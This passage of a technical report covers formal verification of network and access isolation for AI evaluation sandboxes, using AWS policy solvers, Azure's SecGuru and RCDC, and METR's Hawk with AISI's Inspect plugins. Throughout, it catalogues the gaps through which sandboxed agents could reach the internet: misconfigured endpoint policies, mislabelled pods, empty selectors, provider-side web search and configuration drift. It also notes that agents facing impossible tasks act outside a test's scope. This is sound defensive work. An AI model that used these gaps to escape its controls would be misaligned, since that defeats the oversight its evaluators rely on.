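&\;\;\vee\; (p = \text{agent-role} \wedge a = \text{putObject} \wedge \text{“eval-results/” prefixOf } r)\bigr]\\
&\wedge\; \neg(\text{“eval-tasks/” prefixOf } r) \;\wedge\; \neg(\text{“eval-results/” prefixOf } r).
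\end{aligned}$$

Both alternatives contradict the last line, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". No request through the endpoint can reach an outsider's bucket, whatever credentials the agent has found.

The proof covers only requests through this endpoint. The package mirror can reach the storage service over the internet instead, so mirror-role still needs its own check.

### Data perimeters and organisation-wide policies

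The tightened endpoint policy is part of what AWS customers call a *data perimeter*, a set of policies that together let only trusted identities use only trusted resources, and only from expected networks. The network condition usually goes in the bucket's policy. AWS's *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (2020) gives a sample policy that lets one account read a bucket's files but denies every request from outside a particular virtual network. With such a policy on eval-tasks, someone who obtained agent-role's credentials couldn't use them to read the bucket from a machine at home, the way the intruder used Capital One's.

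A company with many AWS accounts can also set limits for all of them at once. A *service control policy* caps what the company's identities can do, and a *resource control policy* caps what anyone can do to the company's resources. If an engineer gives agent-role permission to write to every bucket, a service control policy can still block that role from writing to buckets outside the company.

But neither kind of policy applies when an agent uses an outsider's credentials to write to an outsider's bucket:

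| Request through the endpoint | Service control policy | Resource control policy | Endpoint policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-role to the evaluator's bucket | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| agent-role to an outsider's bucket | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| Outsider's credentials to the evaluator's bucket | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| Outsider's credentials to an outsider's bucket | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |

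An evaluator with strict company-wide policies therefore still needs to check the endpoint.

The policies also interact, so a tool can't simply analyze each one and combine the answers. Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, give the example of a role called Ace, in account 111, that asks to read from a bucket called Photo, in account 222. Because the request crosses accounts, both sides have to permit it. Ace's own policy does. Photo's policy doesn't mention Ace but grants access to account 111 as a whole, and that account can pass the access on to its roles. If $I$ is Ace's policy, $R$ is Photo's policy and neither contains a matching deny, AWS grants the request when

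$$I(\text{Ace}) \;\wedge\; \bigl(R(\text{Ace}) \vee R(111)\bigr).$$

A tool that checked only $I(\text{Ace}) \wedge R(\text{Ace})$ would wrongly report that Ace has no access.

Barnett and colleagues built a tool that handles these combinations. Amazon uses it internally, for example to check a change to its service control policies before applying it. The tool's median response time over a million requests was 182 milliseconds, fast enough for a launch check. It combines policies attached to identities and resources, the two company-wide kinds, and permissions boundaries (caps on a single identity). Endpoint policies aren't on the list, so a sandbox owner should check those separately.

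An evaluator could also write its own checker. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes one that the software company Stedi built on the freely available solver Z3. Stedi uses it to help show that its own staff can't access customers' data.

### Turning formulas into findings

Comparing policies requires a specification, and many customers don't have one or don't know how to write one. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco et al., 2020) therefore replaces the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?" The program it describes produces a short list of findings, and the customer decides whether each one is acceptable.

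Their example is a policy with three statements. It allows requests from the networks vpc-a and vpc-b, allows requests from the organisation o-2, and denies requests from vpc-b unless they come from the organisation o-1. Only the values named in the policy matter, so every possible request falls into one of nine groups:

| | o-1 | o-2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| vpc-a | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
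| vpc-b | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Any other network | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

Because the organisation is irrelevant for vpc-a, the program can describe the policy accurately without listing all five allowed groups. It starts with the broadest description, "any network, any organisation", and uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows a request that no narrower description would cover. Such a request would come from a network and an organisation that the policy doesn't name, and the policy denies it. The program then narrows one field at a time. It keeps "vpc-a, any organisation" and "any network, o-2", and rejects "vpc-b, any organisation" and "any network, o-1". Finally, it narrows both fields and keeps "vpc-b, o-1", which brings the total to three findings from six queries.

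The findings cover every request the policy allows, so a customer who judges every finding safe can conclude that the policy is safe. The findings may also cover a few requests the policy denies. For example, "Any network, o-2" includes requests from vpc-b. Leaving those out would require an exception in the finding and make it harder to read.

Backes and colleagues tested the method on 165 of the more complicated policies in real use. For 64% of them, the method produced at most a fifth of the possible findings, and all but one policy took less than 430 milliseconds per finding. They didn't test whether customers judge the findings correctly. Someone who doesn't know that vpc-b is where the agents run may approve a finding that should have stopped the test.

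Removing the need for a specification helped Amazon's use of solvers grow from about a thousand calls a day to a billion within five years. *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that the solver cvc5 now processes about a billion calls a day across several Amazon products. Rungta (2022) says that Amazon kept the older solver when it adopted cvc5 for Zelkova, because replacing it would have slowed down some checks. Amazon therefore has more solvers to trust. Since Zelkova takes the first answer, one solver that wrongly returned "unsatisfiable" could hide a violation.

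### What IAM Access Analyzer checks now

AWS offers these analyses as IAM Access Analyzer (IAM is Identity and Access Management, AWS's permission system). The customer chooses a *zone of trust*, either one account or a whole organisation. The free external analysis reports when a policy lets someone outside the zone use a resource inside it. If an engineer made the eval-results bucket publicly readable, this analysis would report it.

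Like Amazon Inspector's network scan, the external analysis checks only for inbound access. It wouldn't report an agent writing to an outsider's bucket, because that bucket isn't one of the customer's resources. AWS also doesn't list endpoints among the resource types that the analysis covers.

A separate AWS feature blocks public access to buckets, but it uses a narrower test. D'Antoni (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control*, explains that the feature treats a policy as public if the policy grants access beyond a small set of trusted entities, which the feature takes from the policy itself. A bucket shared with one wrong account would therefore not count as public, because the policy names that account.

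The internal analysis evaluates several kinds of policy together and lists which of the customer's own users and roles can reach selected buckets and databases. AWS launched it on 17 June 2025 (Patel and Ivanou, *AWS Partners enhance cloud security with new IAM Access Analyzer internal access*). An evaluator could use it to confirm that agent-role can't read the company's payroll files, provided someone has selected the payroll bucket for analysis.

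Neither analysis updates fast enough to be used for approving a launch. AWS says external findings can take about 30 minutes to reflect a policy change, or up to 24 hours if the change is to a resource control policy. The internal analysis rescans once a day. A new environment could therefore run for hours before a finding appeared.

*Custom policy checks* suit a launch script better because they analyze a policy on request. One kind tests whether a policy allows particular actions. Another detects whether a change makes a policy more permissive than its previous version (AWS, 2025). This second check doesn't flag access that the previous version already allowed, so if last month's policy let agents write to any bucket, an unchanged copy would pass.

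Access Analyzer also reports permissions that nobody has used recently, and these reports have appeared in AWS's central security console since May 2026 (AWS, 2026). Removing unused permissions is sensible, but past use is a poor guide to what an agent should be allowed to do. For example, Access Analyzer can write a policy from a log of past activity, and that policy could include a permission the agent used but was never supposed to have.

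### Proving that the engine follows the policy

A proof about a policy is useful only if AWS enforces the policy as written. Its authorization engine decides whether to allow a request 1.2 billion times a second, according to IT Brew's *AWS doubles down on IAM and network protection capabilities at re:Inforce* (2025). If the engine ignored a deny statement, Zelkova could correctly prove that a policy forbids a request, and AWS would still grant it.

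*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes how Amazon spent four years replacing its authorization engine with a verified one. The team wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They first wrote a simple specification of the old engine's behavior, based on its code and documentation, and proved 52 properties of the specification, including that a matching deny always overrides an allow. They then wrote a faster program and proved that it gives the same answer as the specification for every input. For example, the specification handles wildcards by trying every way a pattern could match, which can take exponential time, while the faster program takes time proportional to at most the square of the input's length.

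Before launch, Amazon ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests and found seven mismatches, all caused by errors or omissions in the specification rather than in the proofs. After corrections, the two engines agreed on $10^{15}$ decisions. Amazon put the new engine into service in 2024, and it is three times as fast as the old one.

The new engine was meant to match the old one, so it may also have inherited any flaw that the 52 properties didn't cover. The proof relies on about 1,500 lines of assumptions about Java's standard libraries, and on a compiler that Amazon tested but didn't verify. The proof also starts from the request as the engine receives it. If a storage service described a request incorrectly, the engine's decision could be correct for that description but wrong for the actual request.

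The analysis also has to agree with the engine, and Amazon checks this by testing. Barnett and colleagues compared their model with the running engine on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the two agreed every time. The tests covered the ways different kinds of policy can combine, but not the many ways of writing a single policy. For those, Barnett and colleagues rely on Zelkova's years of use and testing. The comparison also revealed two unusual cases missing from AWS's public documentation, so an outsider who built a checker from the documentation alone could have got them wrong.

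### Cedar, a language designed for analysis

IAM dates from 2011, several years before Zelkova, and its policy language wasn't designed for analysis by solvers. Amazon designed a newer language, Cedar, to be easy to analyze. Developers use Cedar to write access rules for their own applications, so it doesn't replace the policies on AWS's storage service. An evaluator could use Cedar for services it builds itself, such as the package mirror.

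*Cedar* describes the language's logical encoding as sound and complete. Completeness here means that translating policies into formulas introduces no false alarms. Analysts can use the encoding to check that rewriting a set of policies hasn't changed what it permits.

Cedar's developers wrote a simple model of the program in Dafny, proved safety and security properties of the model, and ran millions of random tests to check that the running program, written in Rust, gives the same answers. AWS's *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023) reports that this process uncovered dozens of bugs, some in the program and some in the model. Programmers can keep working in an ordinary language with this approach, but the tests could miss a rare disagreement between the model and the program. For the AWS engine, the proof covers the Dafny code from which Amazon generates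 the running program, so fewer errors are left for testing to find.

A developer using Cedar can supply a schema that describes the application's users, resources and actions. One theorem about Cedar shows that if the policies fit the schema, and the schema fits the data and the request, then evaluating the request produces no type errors, such as comparing a number with a name. The result is useful for a sandbox because a rule that fails with an error can't be relied on to block anything. But the theorem doesn't show that the rule blocks the right requests.

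### Credentials, changes and side effects

AWS's access policies don't govern keys to other companies' services. Suppose a task file contains a key for publishing packages to a public registry. The agents have no route to the registry, so they could use the key only through an allowed service. If the package mirror forwards uploads as well as downloads, an agent could publish a package even if every AWS policy check passed. The evaluator can configure the mirror to refuse uploads and keep such keys out of the sandbox. Software can search files for text that looks like a key, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the files contain no keys.

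Stolen AWS credentials are easier to deal with. If an agent obtained mirror-role's credentials, the proof about agent-role would no longer describe what the agent could do, but the tightened endpoint policy would still block requests made with them because it allows only agent-role.

A policy can also change during a run, and the agent may be able to change it. The launch check should therefore confirm that no identity available to agents can edit policies. It should also account for roles that can take on other roles. The rule resembles the one that Tiros uses for chains of SSH connections:

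$$\mathrm{canUse}(j) \leftarrow \mathrm{canUse}(i) \wedge \mathrm{mayAssume}(i,j).$$

This gives every role an agent could eventually use, starting from agent-role. The check has to cover all of them, but it can't prevent an authorised employee from changing a policy during the test.

Some permitted actions have effects outside the sandbox that a policy comparison doesn't show. For example, an administrator may have set the eval-results bucket to copy each new file to a second bucket. The agent's write is allowed and satisfies the specification, but an AWS service then copies the data to the second bucket. Access Analyzer doesn't currently report access by AWS's services, so the evaluator has to look up the bucket's copying and notification settings and check the second bucket too.

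Permission to start new machines is even riskier. An agent with that permission could start a machine in the account's default virtual network, where the machine would normally have internet access and be outside the set $A$ that the network proof covers. The specification for agent-role must therefore forbid actions that create machines or alter the network, as well as those that move data.

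## Microsoft Azure's continuous checks: keeping a proof true as settings change

A launch check covers only the settings at that moment, so a later change can put the agents online. *Configuration drift*, when live settings depart from the intended ones, is a constant risk in Microsoft's cloud, Azure, where engineers make thousands of network changes a day (Tantsura, 2022, *The only constant in life is change*). Azure deals with drift by repeating its proofs. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) reports that Azure has used a tool called SecGuru to check its firewall rules since 2013.

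### A rule list as one formula

Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies*, explain how SecGuru translates a list of firewall rules into a formula for the solver Z3. A router reads its rules in order, applies the first one that matches the packet, and drops the packet if none does. Let $r_i(x)$ mean that packet $x$ matches rule $i$, and let $P_i(x)$ mean that the list from rule $i$ onwards lets $x$ through. For a list of $n$ rules,

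$$P_i = \begin{cases} r_i \vee P_{i+1} & \text{if rule } i \text{ permits} \\ \neg r_i \wedge P_{i+1} & \text{if rule } i \text{ denies} \end{cases} \qquad P_{n+1} = \text{false}.$$

$P_1$ describes the whole list and grows only in proportion to the number of rules. SecGuru compares $P_1$ with a *contract*, which specifies traffic that the list must allow or deny.

Suppose an evaluator moves the example environment to a provider whose firewalls read rules in order, and gives each container this outbound list:

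| Rule | Action | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | Any packet to an address outside 10.0.0.0/16 |
| 2 | Deny | Any packet to 10.0.1.0/24 (the other agents) |
| 3 | Permit | TCP packets to any address on port 443 |

For a TCP packet to address $d$ and port $q$, the formula is

$$P = d \in 10.0.0.0/16 \;\wedge\; d \notin 10.0.1.0/24 \;\wedge\; q = 443.$$

While debugging, an engineer moves the permit rule to the top. The formula becomes

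$$P' = (q = 443) \;\vee\; \bigl(d \in 10.0.0.0/16 \wedge d \notin 10.0.1.0/24 \wedge \text{false}\bigr) = (q = 443).$$

The two deny rules now do nothing, because the firewall lets through all packets on port 443 before reaching them and would drop all others anyway. If the contract denies all traffic to outside addresses, the solver finds a violation, such as port 443 at 203.0.113.9. The route table still keeps the agents offline, but if it changed, the firewall would no longer block their traffic on port 443. A reviewer could easily miss this, since both versions contain the same three rules.

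SecGuru can also compare the two versions directly by solving $P' \wedge \neg P$. In this case, the new order opens port 443 at 4,294,902,016 addresses, far too many to list one counterexample at a time. SecGuru therefore widens each counterexample to the largest range that still satisfies the formula, and then looks for another outside that range. The result here is three ranges:

- 0.0.0.0 to 9.255.255.255
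- 10.0.1.0 to 10.0.1.255
- 10.1.0.0 to 255.255.255.255

The formulas can include details that people tend to overlook. Jayaraman and colleagues give the example of a rule that permits "established" TCP traffic, meaning replies within an existing connection. The router doesn't track connections, so it looks for a marker that replies carry. SecGuru's comparison showed that the rule admits every valid kind of TCP packet except the kind that opens a connection. In a sandbox, such a rule would stop ordinary web browsing but still violate the egress property, which covers all packets.

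Checking a contract against Azure's real lists, most of which had 200 to 1,000 rules, took 0.3 seconds on average. Checking an artificial firewall list of 15,000 rules took 38 seconds. Comparing two unrelated lists of that size could take an hour, but engineers normally compare successive versions of the same list.

### Shrinking a list of 3,000 rules

One of Azure's older lists for filtering traffic between its network and the internet had grown to more than 3,000 rules through years of manual edits, and updates often caused outages. Jayaraman and colleagues wrote contracts for the connections they understood and left the rest unspecified. They ran all the contracts before each change and added new ones after it. This let them cut the list to fewer than 1,000 rules without a major outage.

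This was a sensible way to keep a network running, but a sandbox needs a stricter approach. The contracts protected known connections but did not cover unspecified traffic, some of which may have been unwanted. The egress property covers all traffic because it forbids every destination outside $D$.

SecGuru also runs continuously. *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure* (Bjørner and Jayaraman, 2015) reports that it checked rule lists on every router update and once a day, for a total of more than 40,000 checks a month. It raised about one alert a day while Azure was building out its data centres, and a typical alert covered about 16,000 wrongly treated addresses. That is roughly one alert per 1,300 checks, but the daily rechecks of unchanged lists lower this rate, so it is a poor estimate of how often a new configuration is wrong.

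Jayaraman and colleagues found that deviations often came from administrators fixing live problems. Evaluators should expect the same when an agent's task fails and someone loosens a setting to find out why.

Azure's contracts rarely change except for the addresses in them, so SecGuru's monitoring system stores templates and fills in the addresses for each data centre. An evaluator with many sandboxes could use one template for the egress property and fill in $A$ and $D$ for each sandbox.

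### Splitting a network-wide goal into local contracts

A router's forwarding table determines where it sends the packets that its firewall rules accept. Azure checks these tables with another tool, RCDC (Reality Checker for Data Centers). The goal is for traffic to be able to get from any rack of machines to any other by every shortest path. Checking this directly would require a copy of every table from the same moment. That is hard to get because forwarding tables in a large data centre change constantly, according to *Libra*, a paper on a Google verification tool. If the tables arrive over the course of a minute, together they may describe a state the network was never in.

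Padhye and colleagues avoid the network-wide snapshot by giving each device its own *local contracts*. This works because Azure's data centres have a fixed design. Each rack has a switch, and layers of routers above it join racks into clusters and clusters into a data centre. Under the simplified contracts that Bjørner and Jayaraman give, a rack's switch must send traffic for another cluster to a router in the layer above. It must send traffic for its own cluster either to a machine in the rack or to a router above that belongs to the same cluster.

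To see why local checks are enough, let $\mathrm{dist}(r,d)$ be the number of hops from router $r$ to destination $d$ in the intended design, and let $\mathrm{next}(r,d)$ be the set of devices to which $r$ may forward the packet. In simplified form, the contracts require that whenever $\mathrm{dist}(r,d) > 0$,

$$\mathrm{next}(r,d) \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad \forall n \in \mathrm{next}(r,d):\ \mathrm{dist}(n,d) = \mathrm{dist}(r,d) - 1.$$

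A packet three hops from its destination is two hops away after the next router, then one, and then it arrives. It can't loop, because every hop brings it closer. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2022) note in *Switch as a Verifier* that Azure's researchers compare local contracts to loop invariants, which are conditions that a programmer proves for one pass through a loop to establish a result for every pass.

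Each check needs only one router's table, so Azure can run the checks in parallel, and the work grows with the number of routers rather than the number of paths between them. Microsoft's *Hyperscale cloud reliability and the art of organic collaboration* describes checking hundreds of thousands of routers, with trillions of paths, in minutes. According to Nikolaj Bjørner's staff page at Microsoft, SecGuru and RCDC make over five billion solver queries a day.

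The checks have found configuration mistakes, software bugs, faulty hardware and errors that engineers introduced while troubleshooting. Bjørner and Jayaraman describe a fault that is especially hard to notice, in which someone misconfigures all but one of several routers that share the same job. Traffic and test probes keep flowing through the correctly configured router until it goes offline.

It is harder to say how much the checks have reduced failures. The Register's *Microsoft reveals network simulator that keeps Azure alive* (2017) reproduces two years of Microsoft outage data, in which configuration bugs caused 27% of outages and hardware failures 29%. *Model-Based Diagnosis* (2025) cites an unnamed cloud provider that credits verification tools with greatly reducing its configuration errors and now attributes 66% of its network failures to switch hardware. The two sets of figures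 may come from different companies. They also count failures that disrupt a service. An open route out of a sandbox could go unnoticed for much longer because it causes no disruption.

As Xiang and colleagues point out, RCDC can verify only the shortest-path requirement. An evaluator needs nearly the opposite, a proof that packets can't arrive somewhere. The Azure papers don't give local contracts for this, but a similar argument works. Let $S$ be the set of devices that the agents' packets may visit, including every machine in $A$. If

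$$\forall r \in S,\ \forall d,\ \forall n \in \mathrm{next}(r,d):\quad n \in S,$$

then no packet can leave $S$, because no device in $S$ will pass it to one outside. In the example environment, this means that the agent subnet's route table must have only local entries, and the service machines must not forward other machines' packets. An engineer who changes one device has to recheck only that device's contract. But the contracts don't restrict new connections that the package mirror makes for itself.

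### Before a change, after it, or not at all

Azure also checks changes before applying them. Tantsura describes a simulator that models an entire Azure region, with up to 10,000 routers, in minutes. An emulator runs the routers' real software, bugs included, but covers about 100 routers and takes around an hour. An engineer applies the change to an emulated copy of the network, and Z3 verifies the result. To keep the simulator accurate, Azure compares its predictions every day with the tables on production switches.

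Checking a change before it is applied can stop a mistake from taking effect, but the network may change between the check and the update. Suppose one engineer wants to add a NAT route to the agent subnet, and another wants to open the containers' firewall. Each change passes when checked against the current settings, because the firewall would block packets on the new route, and opening the firewall alone would leave packets with no route out. If both changes are applied, the agents can reach the internet. Engineers can prevent this by applying changes one at a time and checking each against the settings left by the last. Even then, someone may bypass the check by changing a setting by hand.

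Checks of the live network catch drift whatever its cause. Azure pulls forwarding tables from more than 100,000 devices and checks them continuously, and a violation triggers automatic or manual repair. But the network is exposed until the next check, and a short-lived change may go undetected. If someone opens a route for ten minutes at a random time, a daily check has a $10/1440 \approx 0.7\%$ chance of detecting it. SecGuru's checks on every update reduce this gap but may not close it, because its monitoring system detects updates by polling the devices at intervals and can miss a change reversed between two polls.

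Repairs take time too. In *Zenith*, Namyar, Ghavidel and colleagues (2025) proved that their network controller eventually brings the network into line with its operators' intent. The proof puts no limit on how long this takes, and an agent can do a lot of damage in a few minutes. A live check on a sandbox should therefore pause the agents as soon as it finds a violation and leave the repair for later.

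Live settings can also differ from what the hardware does. *Hydra* (Renganathan, 2023) notes that a modern data-centre switch runs on more than ten million lines of code, and proposes verifying a running network's behaviour as well as checking a model of the network.

The remaining option is to forbid dangerous changes. On Azure, a company can write security rules centrally and deploy them to a group of networks. The rules go only to group members in the regions the administrator selects (Finn, 2024, *Azure Back To School 2024*). A new network outside the group would lack this protection, and one that joins late may be exposed until the rules are applied. On AWS, a service control policy could stop everyone except the launch program from editing a sandbox's routes. However, a request that AWS accepted just before the policy took effect might still go through, and whoever controls the policy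 can remove it.

Azure can't freeze its network, because it has to add capacity and repair faults while customers are using it. An evaluation sandbox can keep its settings fixed during a run, because if a task fails, an engineer can stop the run, fix the settings and launch a new environment with a new proof. The safest arrangement is probably to lock the settings, check them, start the agents only if the check passes, and keep the lock until the run ends. Live checks would then be a backup in case the lock fails.

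### What a record of isolation would contain

Bjørner and Jayaraman note that SecGuru produces a certificate when a router's configuration is correct, which helps engineers rule out causes during an outage. They don't describe a record for a single AI evaluation, so the contents proposed here for such a record are inferred from how the checks work.

Let $C(t)$ be the configuration at time $t$, and suppose a run lasts from $s$ to $e$. The record has to support the claim

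$$\forall t \in [s,e]:\quad \mathrm{Safe}(C(t), D).$$

One proof is enough for a run if no settings change during it. If they change $k$ times, each of the $k+1$ configurations needs a proof, as does any mixed state that occurs while an update is only partly in place. The harmful runs in the 2026 incidents were long enough that a proof made at launch would often have had to stay valid overnight.

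For a ten-hour run in the example environment, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Snapshot identity | A hash of the exported routes, firewall rules, access policies and name-resolution rules |
| Specification | $A$ = every container in 10.0.1.0/24; $D$ = the four approved addresses; approved by the lab and the tester |
| Solver result | "Unsatisfiable", with the solver's version, the version of the network model and a proof file |
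| Time span | 09:00 to 19:00, with the provider's log showing no changes |
| Link to the run | The run number and the provider's identifiers for its containers, which also appear in the snapshot |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is altered. It identifies the snapshot but doesn't show that the agents ran in the environment the snapshot describes. An engineer could verify a clean environment and then launch the agents in an older copy. Before starting the agents, the launch program should therefore read the containers' identifiers from the provider and confirm that the snapshot includes them. The record also needs the provider's log, because settings could change during a run and be changed back before it ends, leaving the first and last snapshots identical.

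### How an outsider could check the record

An AI lab, or an auditor acting for it, could start by rerunning the query. This requires the snapshot and the network model, which the testing company or cloud provider may want to keep confidential. Using a different solver would reduce the risk that a wrong answer caused by a solver bug goes unnoticed. Bjørner describes Z3 as having an "enormous trusted base" and lists proof formats that let a separate program check its answers. The auditor also has to confirm that the formula came from the real settings.

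The auditor can do this by exporting the settings directly from the cloud provider with read-only access and comparing their hash with the one in the record. Alternatively, the provider could sign each snapshot, so the auditor wouldn't need access to the account. In both cases the auditor must trust the provider, but no longer has to trust the testing company's copy.

The testing company could also send the lab the hash before each run, so that if an incident came to light months later, the company couldn't substitute a safer snapshot without the lab noticing. The company should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, because sandbox configurations can be so similar, an outsider might guess one and confirm the guess by computing its hash.

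Missing records are harder to detect than false ones, because a company could file perfect records for most runs and none for the rest. Agents need the lab's model to run, so if the testing company calls it through the lab's API, the lab's logs show when each run took place. Every run in the logs should have a matching record. A run without one should count as unverified, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

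## How METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic restrict network access in tests

A record of isolation needs a written list of permitted destinations and a check that the settings allow only those destinations. METR, the evaluator investigating the 2026 incidents, has software called Hawk that produces the list but doesn't yet run the check. Hawk runs AI evaluations, with the agent's commands running in sandboxes on a *container cluster*, a group of machines that together run many containers. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, manages the cluster.

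### Who decides what a sandbox may contact

By default, a Hawk sandbox has no internet access and can contact only the other containers in the same test and the cluster's name server, according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*. An evaluator would still have to check whether that server forwards lookups of outside names, since lookups can carry data out.

Hawk has two isolation levels. At *standard*, a task's author decides whether to open the network, and one line in the task's settings file can put the whole sandbox online. At *strict*, the person launching an *eval set* (a batch of tasks) decides what network access to allow, and a task can't expand it. Strict also removes the containers' special privileges and puts a stronger barrier between them and the host's kernel. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, an eval set runs at standard unless it specifies strict or the operator has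 made strict the default.

Suppose someone launches an eval set at strict that allows no internet access, and one of its tasks asks for it. Hawk refuses to start the run and names the offending setting. If the eval set does allow some hosts, Hawk replaces the task's list with the eval set's. Let $D_T$ be the task's list and $D_E$ the eval set's. For any run that starts, the list in force is

$$D = \begin{cases} D_T & \text{at standard} \\ D_E & \text{at strict.} \end{cases}$$

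At strict, an auditor can therefore read the intended destinations from one file, however many tasks the eval set contains.

Hawk silently drops any host that is in $D_T$ but not in $D_E$, so the agent sees only failed connections. This is safe for the network, but it can make a task impossible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to complete it, which makes them more likely to act outside the test's scope. The launch program would be safer if it stopped and listed the missing hosts.

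METR acknowledges that Hawk doesn't yet probe the sandbox or validate its settings automatically before a cybersecurity test. METR advises people to generate the final settings and read them. But when a sandbox uses Hawk's proxy, the field that normally lists allowed domains is empty and the real list is in a separate network policy. Someone who checked only the usual field could conclude that the sandbox was offline.

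### Internet access through the model's provider

An agent in a sandbox with no internet access may still be able to use the web, because some AI companies offer web search and code execution on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR recommends treating these tools as network access. On Hawk installations that restrict them, the service that passes requests to the AI company rejects any request for web search, a networked code-execution container, or a file at a web address. The error message doesn't mention the setting that would allow the request, because the model under test may read it.

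The example environment has this gap. The agent program runs inside the sandbox and writes its own requests to the model gateway at 10.0.2.10. That address is in $D$, so the egress property holds even if the agent asks the provider to search the web. Closing the gap requires a second property, about what the gateway forwards. If $K$ is the set of request features that someone has reviewed and found to involve no internet access, then

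$$\forall q:\quad \mathrm{forward}(q) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{features}(q) \subseteq K.$$

A list of forbidden features would be weaker, because the provider could add a tool that isn't on the list. Hawk's service takes the safer approach to message content by rejecting any type it doesn't recognise.

### The sandbox plugins for AISI's Inspect

Hawk runs its tests with Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework. AISI released three sandbox plugins for it. The Docker Compose plugin is the easiest to start with, the Kubernetes plugin is for larger and more complex environments, and the Proxmox plugin, for high-risk tests, runs each sandbox as a virtual machine. AISI's *Inspect Extensions* also lists plugins for AWS's virtual machines and for other container services. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the toolkit,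 so a proof about its network rules could be useful to several evaluators, and an error in those rules could affect all of them.

The Kubernetes plugin's settings include domain names, address ranges and broader categories such as "world". Hawk turns a task's settings into rules for Cilium, a program that filters network traffic on the cluster. The plugin also lets a task turn network policies off, but Hawk rejects such tasks at the strict setting.

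The choice of plugin affects what a proof covers. METR warns that its Cilium rules don't apply when someone runs the same task on Docker or on AWS's virtual machines, and tells users to verify isolation separately there. A solver's result for the Kubernetes version therefore doesn't cover the others.

All these plugins keep Inspect outside the sandbox. AISI is considering the risk that an agent might attack Inspect through the data the agent sends back. In Hawk, the program that runs Inspect has open internet access, so an agent that took over that program would have internet access regardless of the sandbox's rules. A proof that the sandbox blocks outbound traffic therefore has to include that program in its trusted base.

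### How a cluster enforces a network policy

Kubernetes groups containers into *pods*, each with its own network address and a set of *labels* such as "role=agent". Enforcing a network policy takes several steps:

1. An engineer submits a policy. It contains a *selector*, which specifies the labels of the pods it applies to, and rules for the traffic those pods may send or receive.
2. Kubernetes stores the policy.
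3. A *network plugin*, such as Cilium, reads the policy, works out which pods match the selector, and installs filters on the machines where those pods run.
4. When a pod sends a packet, the filter on its machine lets the packet through or drops it.

Kubernetes itself does not filter network traffic. A cluster without a plugin that supports network policies still accepts and stores them, but they have no effect. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running AI agents, warns that such clusters "silently ignore" the policy in one of its examples. An engineer who lists the cluster's policies would see the right one and could assume it was working.

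Even with a working plugin, Kubernetes allows all traffic to and from a pod until a policy selects it. An older edition of Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that policies are additive, so if several policies select a pod, it can send any traffic that at least one of them allows. A policy that restricts only incoming traffic leaves outgoing traffic open.

These rules translate easily into logic. Let $E$ mean that the plugin enforces policies, $\mathrm{sel}(P,a)$ that policy $P$ restricts outgoing traffic from pod $a$, and $R_P(d,p)$ that $P$ allows packet $p$ to destination $d$. Then

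$$\mathrm{Allow}(a,d,p) \;=\; \neg E \;\vee\; \bigl(\neg\exists P:\ \mathrm{sel}(P,a)\bigr) \;\vee\; \bigl(\exists P:\ \mathrm{sel}(P,a) \wedge R_P(d,p)\bigr).$$

Suppose an evaluator moves the example environment's agents to a cluster whose machines have a route to the internet because other tests need one. Only the network policy now keeps the agents offline. It selects pods labelled "role=agent" and allows them to contact the four addresses in $D$.

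If an engineer mistypes a new pod's label as "role=agents", no policy selects the pod, so the middle part of the formula is true for every packet. The solver then returns a counterexample, such as a packet from 10.0.1.15 to port 443 at 203.0.113.9.

The engineer corrects the label, but a colleague has added a debugging policy that selects every pod and allows traffic to any address on port 443. The solver returns the same counterexample, this time because of the last part of the formula. The original policy is still correct, so someone who reviewed only that policy would find nothing wrong.

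*The colleague deletes the debugging policy.* If the plugin is working, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", because a violating packet would need a destination both inside and outside $D$. But a checker whose model leaves out $E$ would return the same answer even on a cluster with no plugin, where the agents could reach the internet.

An evaluator can easily check whether a plugin is present, but whether it filters correctly depends on its code. Kubernetes (2021) introduced Cyclonus, a tool that tests how well plugins implement network policies. Agent Sandbox's Cilium example includes a script that tries both allowed and forbidden connections and reports failure if any result is wrong. An evaluator could run a similar script alongside the solver at launch.

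Empty selectors are another source of error. Cilium's *Layer 3 Examples* states that an empty selector allows all traffic. A reviewer could easily take a blank field to mean that nothing is allowed, and a template that failed to fill in a value might leave a selector empty.

### What Hawk adds to the Kubernetes defaults

Kubernetes allows pods outbound access by default, and Hawk reverses this. A cluster-wide policy selects every pod in the parts of the cluster set aside for sandboxes, whatever its labels, and a pod has no outbound access unless a rule allows it. A mislabelled pod would therefore be offline. This removes the middle part of the formula, but an extra policy could still add permissions.

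The same policy blocks some destinations outright, including the metadata services that AWS's firewall rules can't block. Cilium's deny rules override its allow rules, so a policy carelessly added for debugging can't reopen those destinations.

Hawk's sandboxes share a NAT gateway, so there is a route to the internet even from an ordinary sandbox that is meant to be offline. A check that considers routes but ignores firewall rules would therefore return "satisfiable" for that sandbox. Some of Hawk's sandboxes don't rely on firewall rules for isolation because they run in virtual machines with no network card. When these sandboxes are allowed to contact named hosts, their traffic goes through a proxy outside the virtual machine.

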